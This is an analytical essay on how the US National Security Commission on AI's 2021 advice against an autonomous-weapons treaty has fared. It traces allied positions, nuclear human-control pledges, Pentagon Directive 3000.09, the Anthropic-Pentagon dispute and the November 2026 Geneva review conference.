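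China's position is harder to determine. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them, and it defined them so narrowly that the ban would not have covered most real weapons. In 2020 it called for a binding agreement to regulate them. The commissioners mentioned neither position in Chapter 4. The narrow definition gives some reason to doubt how much China was offering, but the commission should have reported the offer and explained those doubts. By September 2026 China was speaking more vaguely, welcoming the expert group's text and hoping for a "mutually acceptable" plan for further work.

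The commissioners were also inconsistent about political pressure. They said that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not help put pressure on the worst offenders. Yet the commissioners wanted the United States to lead "a strong international pressure campaign" to condemn Russia and China if they refused the nuclear pledge. The commissioners did not explain why condemnation would be useful in one case and not the other.

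The commission's contrast between law-abiding countries and Russia looks less clear-cut now. In September 2026, the United States and Russia together forced negotiators to drop safeguards from the expert group's text, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The two countries might still use the weapons differently, but Russian bad faith can't be the whole explanation for the lack of a treaty.

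The best recent evidence for the commission's view is what happened to the landmine ban. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, withdrew from it in 2025 and 2026 because they no longer felt safe giving up a weapon that Russia kept. Countries near Russia could feel the same way about a ban on autonomous weapons.

### Did any US ally support a ban?

The commissioners worried that a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons would divide US allies and make it harder for their forces to fight together. They added in endnote 21 that by March 2021 no country with a US "mutual defense agreement" had backed such a treaty.

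Taken literally, this was wrong. The Rio Treaty of 1947 commits the United States and many Latin American countries to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Brazil is a member, and Dastin and Dave had named it in January 2021 among the thirty countries that wanted a ban. Chile, also a member, proposed at the September 2020 talks to prohibit weapons that humans cannot control, according to Human Rights Watch. Five other members, Argentina, Colombia, Costa Rica, Panama and Peru, were on Human Rights Watch's 2020 list of countries calling for a ban.

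The commissioners were probably thinking of NATO, Japan, South Korea and Australia, whose forces work much more closely with American ones. The endnote seems to have been accurate for those allies. Belgium, Germany and Luxembourg had submitted a joint paper on human control with Austria, Brazil, Chile and others in 2020, but it did not call for a ban.

Some close allies have since moved towards binding rules. Before the November 2026 conference, Belgium joined Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). Belgium is in NATO, and Brazil and Panama are parties to the Rio Treaty. France said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate but would settle for less. Japan and South Korea wanted to keep working within the Convention, with the major military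 powers taking part. Türkiye, also a NATO member, opposed any binding agreement.

In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026 the number had passed 70, according to a briefing by the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026). The campaign also counted 130 countries that supported a binding agreement of some kind and about a dozen that opposed one, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). These figures don't measure support for a total ban, because a binding agreement could regulate most autonomous weapons and prohibit only some.

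The commission was right that the issue could divide US allies, but they have divided over it even without a treaty. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which endnote 21 cites as a precedent for American concerns, partly addresses the commission's fear about joint operations. Most NATO members joined that treaty and the United States did not, but it expressly allows members to take part in military operations with countries that have not joined. Negotiators could write a similar clause for autonomous weapons, although allies would still have to decide whether their own troops could operate a shared system that the treaty banned.

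## Did the report change US policy?

The commission's influence is hard to measure because its main advice on autonomous weapons was to leave US policy unchanged. The United States has opposed a prohibition treaty ever since, but it would probably have done so without the report.

American diplomats had made much of the same case years earlier. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a US working paper for the Convention's members, called the laws of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. Another US paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), used examples from military practice to argue that autonomy could help protect civilians.

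The government statements that match Chapter 4 most closely don't mention the commission, so the remaining evidence of its influence is new measures that resemble its recommendations. This is weaker evidence than an official document crediting the commission would be, because the commission took some of its ideas from experts it met through the Arms Control Association in November 2020. According to Klare, they warned its representatives that if commanders on both sides relied on AI, a battle could move too fast for people to understand or stop. If the government later acted on the experts' proposals, it may have heard them from the experts themselves or reached the same view by itself.

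| Recommendation | Outcome by December 2026 | Sign of the commission's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | US pledge in 2022; joint statement with China in 2024 | Some, though the pledge restated existing policy |
| Talks with Russia and China | Russian talks suspended in 2022; AI talks with China in 2024 | Weak |
| International standards | Non-binding US declaration in 2023 | Possible, but the Pentagon's own policies explain it too |
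| Research on verification | Commitment to nuclear verification; no clear result for AI-enabled weapons | None visible |
| Research on non-proliferation | No clear result | None visible |

### Human control of nuclear launch

The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to put its pledge in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of US nuclear policy. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) included a pledge to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

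The Pentagon's pledge goes slightly further than the commission's request. The commissioners wanted only humans to authorise a launch, and they expected AI to help with early warning and with checking sensor readings against each other. The pledge also covers the steps that inform the president's decision, though it doesn't stop AI from assisting with them.

The match in timing and place is the best evidence that anyone in government followed Chapter 4, but the review's wording seems to have come from elsewhere. Two months earlier, the United States, Britain and France had made almost the same commitment in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. That paper already contained the phrase about "informing and executing" decisions. The commission may have helped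 to put the subject on the agenda, but the joint work with Britain and France explains the wording at least as well.

China was slower to agree. American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. The next month Tarun Chhabra, director of technology at the White House National Security Council, disclosed that China had not accepted the American position that autonomous systems should be kept out of nuclear launch decisions (The Washington Times, 2024). He called that position "long-stated U.S. policy", which is another reason not to credit the commission with it.

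China had changed its position by November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). China's official summary of the meeting made the same point, according to a news report in Dawn.

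Chhabra's disclosure was a mild form of the public pressure the commission had proposed, but the White House attributed the statement to a "candid and constructive dialogue on AI". Xi's reasons for agreeing are unclear. The statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the software that might shape it.

The pledge has survived a change of president. At a treaty conference in May 2026, the Trump administration repeated that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases", the Arms Control Association reports. Russia told the same conference that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its handling of nuclear weapons. The association also points out that the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions and are not discussing how to put the principle into practice. But the commissioners had asked only for political commitments that nobody could verify, and that recommendation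 has largely been fulfilled, whether or not the report was the cause.

### Talks with Russia and China

The commission wanted the United States to raise AI in its existing strategic talks with Russia. Presidents Biden and Putin restarted those talks in June 2021, but the United States suspended them after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

The suspension also hurt the commission's proposal that the United States, Russia and China negotiate an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on a 1972 agreement that set rules for American and Soviet ships operating near each other. Commanders would know what to expect from another country's autonomous ships and aircraft, which would make an accidental clash less likely. Such an agreement would be easier to negotiate than a ban because nobody would have to inspect software. The three countries have not announced one.

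The United States had no equivalent channel with China. In the 2022 review, the U.S. Department of Defense admitted that it had made "little progress" in strategic dialogue with China "despite consistent U.S. efforts". The Geneva meeting of May 2024 was real progress, and its agenda was close to what the commission had wanted. According to The Washington Times, the American side hoped to agree on a "risk hierarchy" for military AI and to exchange information about testing. The commissioners had likewise wanted to use talks with China to stress the need for rigorous testing.

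Still, the meeting took place more than three years after the commission reported. Biden had asked Xi for it in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT had made AI a subject for heads of government. Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said AI was also chosen because China was reluctant to discuss limits on its growing nuclear arsenal but might be willing to talk about related subjects. Officials could easily have chosen AI for that reason without being influenced by Chapter 4.

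### Standards without a treaty

The commission proposed international standards instead of a treaty. The US government took a similar position from late 2021, when its official Josh Dorosin told a Convention meeting that a "non-binding code of conduct" was the best way to make progress, according to Packet Storm's *US Rejects Calls For Regulating Or Banning Killer Robots*.

In October 2022 the United States joined 69 other countries in a statement on autonomous weapons, which Austria delivered at the UN General Assembly. The statement stressed human control, judgment and responsibility but did not specify whether countries should protect them through law or good practice, so both supporters and opponents of a treaty could sign it.

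The US political declaration on military AI, published at a summit in The Hague in February 2023, is a closer match. It set out non-binding principles based on Pentagon policies, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The commissioners had suggested building international standards from Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. But officials who wanted other countries to adopt American practice would naturally have started with these documents, since both were the Pentagon's own. More than fifty countries eventually endorsed the declaration, though Russia and China did not.

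The February version also included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons. The US government dropped that commitment from the version that countries endorsed that November, so the declaration did less to advance the commission's first recommendation than it might have.

Human Rights Watch criticised the declaration because it was voluntary, and wanted countries to negotiate binding law instead. The State Department told Breaking Defense that it was "not the right time" to start negotiating a binding agreement. The criticism is fair if the aim is to restrain governments that would rather not comply, since each government decides for itself whether its weapons meet the principles. The declaration is more useful among allies that already want to cooperate, which is how the commission had expected standards to work.

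### Research on verification and proliferation

The other two recommendations are much harder to trace. The commission wanted the Departments of Defense and Energy to lead work on verifying limits on AI-enabled weapons. In the 2022 review, the Department of Defense agreed that future arms control would need new verification technology and said it was already investing in some, but it was writing about nuclear weapons. Some of the methods might carry over, but counting warheads is a different task from establishing what a drone's software can do.

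The United States also has less reason to fund research on verification tools while it opposes binding rules in general, because the tools are most useful to a government that expects to sign a treaty. The commission thought its objection to a treaty might weaken as the tools improved, but it relied on a government with little interest in a treaty to develop them.

To limit proliferation, the commissioners proposed features that would stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming an autonomous weapon. The precedent was permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared that technology with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, and the commissioners thought it might do the same with locks for AI. NSCAI conceded in an endnote that AI might have no equivalent, because a technique that made an AI weapon safer might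 also make it fight better, so sharing it would strengthen a rival.

Some of this was already American policy. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required designers to minimise failures that could let unauthorised people take control of a weapon. Locks of this kind would also do little to stop home-made weapons, which the commissioners expected governments to tackle through intelligence and policing. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, warned in November 2026 that some autonomous weapons are now easy to buy or even build, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

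### What happened to Directive 3000.09?

The Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. Pentagon rules require officials to renew, revise or cancel a directive within ten years, and this one dated from November 2012, so it was due for review regardless of what the commission had written.

The new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons kept the standard of appropriate human judgment and still did not prohibit the weapons. It added the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted in 2020, changed which senior officials approve a weapon, and created a working group to advise them. A weapon that defends an uncrewed vehicle or vessel no longer needs senior approval if an operator supervises it and it attacks only equipment.

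These changes fit the commission's view that the existing procedures were sound and needed only to keep up with the technology. Michael Horowitz, who had advised the commission, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, but he had been writing about autonomous weapons for years before the commission existed. The commissioners praised the directive in Chapter 4 and did not ask for a new one.

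The directive appears to remain in force in late 2026, though the evidence is indirect. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the Pentagon's definitions, which would make little sense if the Pentagon had already abandoned them. Congress has also required the Pentagon since fiscal year 2024 to report any change to the directive within 30 days, which makes a quiet repeal less likely but does not prevent one.

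### Anthropic and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Two developments in 2026 show how the Pentagon's approach to autonomy has changed, although nothing suggests that the commission caused either.

The first was a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court voted two to one in September to uphold the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A California court had earlier ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills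 Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The commission let the Pentagon decide how much human judgment each weapon needs. In Chapter 4 of its report, the commission did not consider what should happen if a supplier wanted stricter limits than its customer.

On September 30 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). It would become the military's twelfth combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct US forces in operations. An internal memo two months later set deadlines for the work and aimed to start operations by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The plan fits the commission's wider message that the military should adopt AI faster, but the heavy use of drones in Ukraine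 is a likelier influence than the 2021 report.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The United States made its current case against a treaty in a working paper on November 4, 2026, twelve days before the Convention's review conference opened. It wanted the expert group to spend five more years on a nonbinding text.

The US government made the same humanitarian argument as the commission, but more confidently. The commissioners had written only of a "potential" to reduce mistakes. In a passage that Edwards quotes, the government now wrote that countries' use of autonomy "demonstrates" that it can "reduce the risks to civilians". As with the commission's first judgment, the evidence from missile defence does not apply to weapons that search for people or vehicles to attack among civilians.

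The rest of the American case, as Edwards describes it, differs more from Chapter 4. The government argued that:

- countries can adopt and update nonbinding rules faster as technology changes;
- a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it;
- nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or need new prohibitions.

This US position does not depend on the commission's most distinctive objections, which concerned verification and Russian and Chinese bad faith. It is closer to the American papers of 2017 and 2018. Diplomacy may explain part of the difference, since a government seeking consensus with Russia gains little by calling Russia's promises empty. The difference still matters, because the commission's objection could lapse if inspectors learned to check a weapon's software, while a general preference for nonbinding rules would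 remain.

Russia, Israel and the United States opposed binding rules going into the conference, while most members supported them, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference chair had proposed two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol. Britain, France and Germany suggested starting negotiations without first settling the legal status.

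Russia did the most to obstruct the meeting. NPR reported that it delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Russia then blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other countries continued informally to get around its veto. European diplomats said that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules, as did the United States. Supporters of a treaty, including Austria and Brazil, softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

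On November 21, the negotiators announced a compromise that gives the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons and report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. This was a small step, because the United States had told the UN in 2024 that the group's existing mandate already pointed towards "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument".

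The United States did not get the five years it wanted or a promise that the text would be nonbinding, but it avoided a commitment to negotiate a treaty. Russia would probably have blocked that commitment anyway, so the conference does not show whether the United States would have blocked it alone. For the same reason, there might have been no treaty mandate in 2026 even if the commission had given different advice in 2021 and the government had followed it.

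Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", although she accepted that others might view it less favourably. The Red Cross, which had wanted countries to draft binding rules within a year, said it regretted the result. The Campaign called the agreement a "watered-down mandate", ABC News reported.
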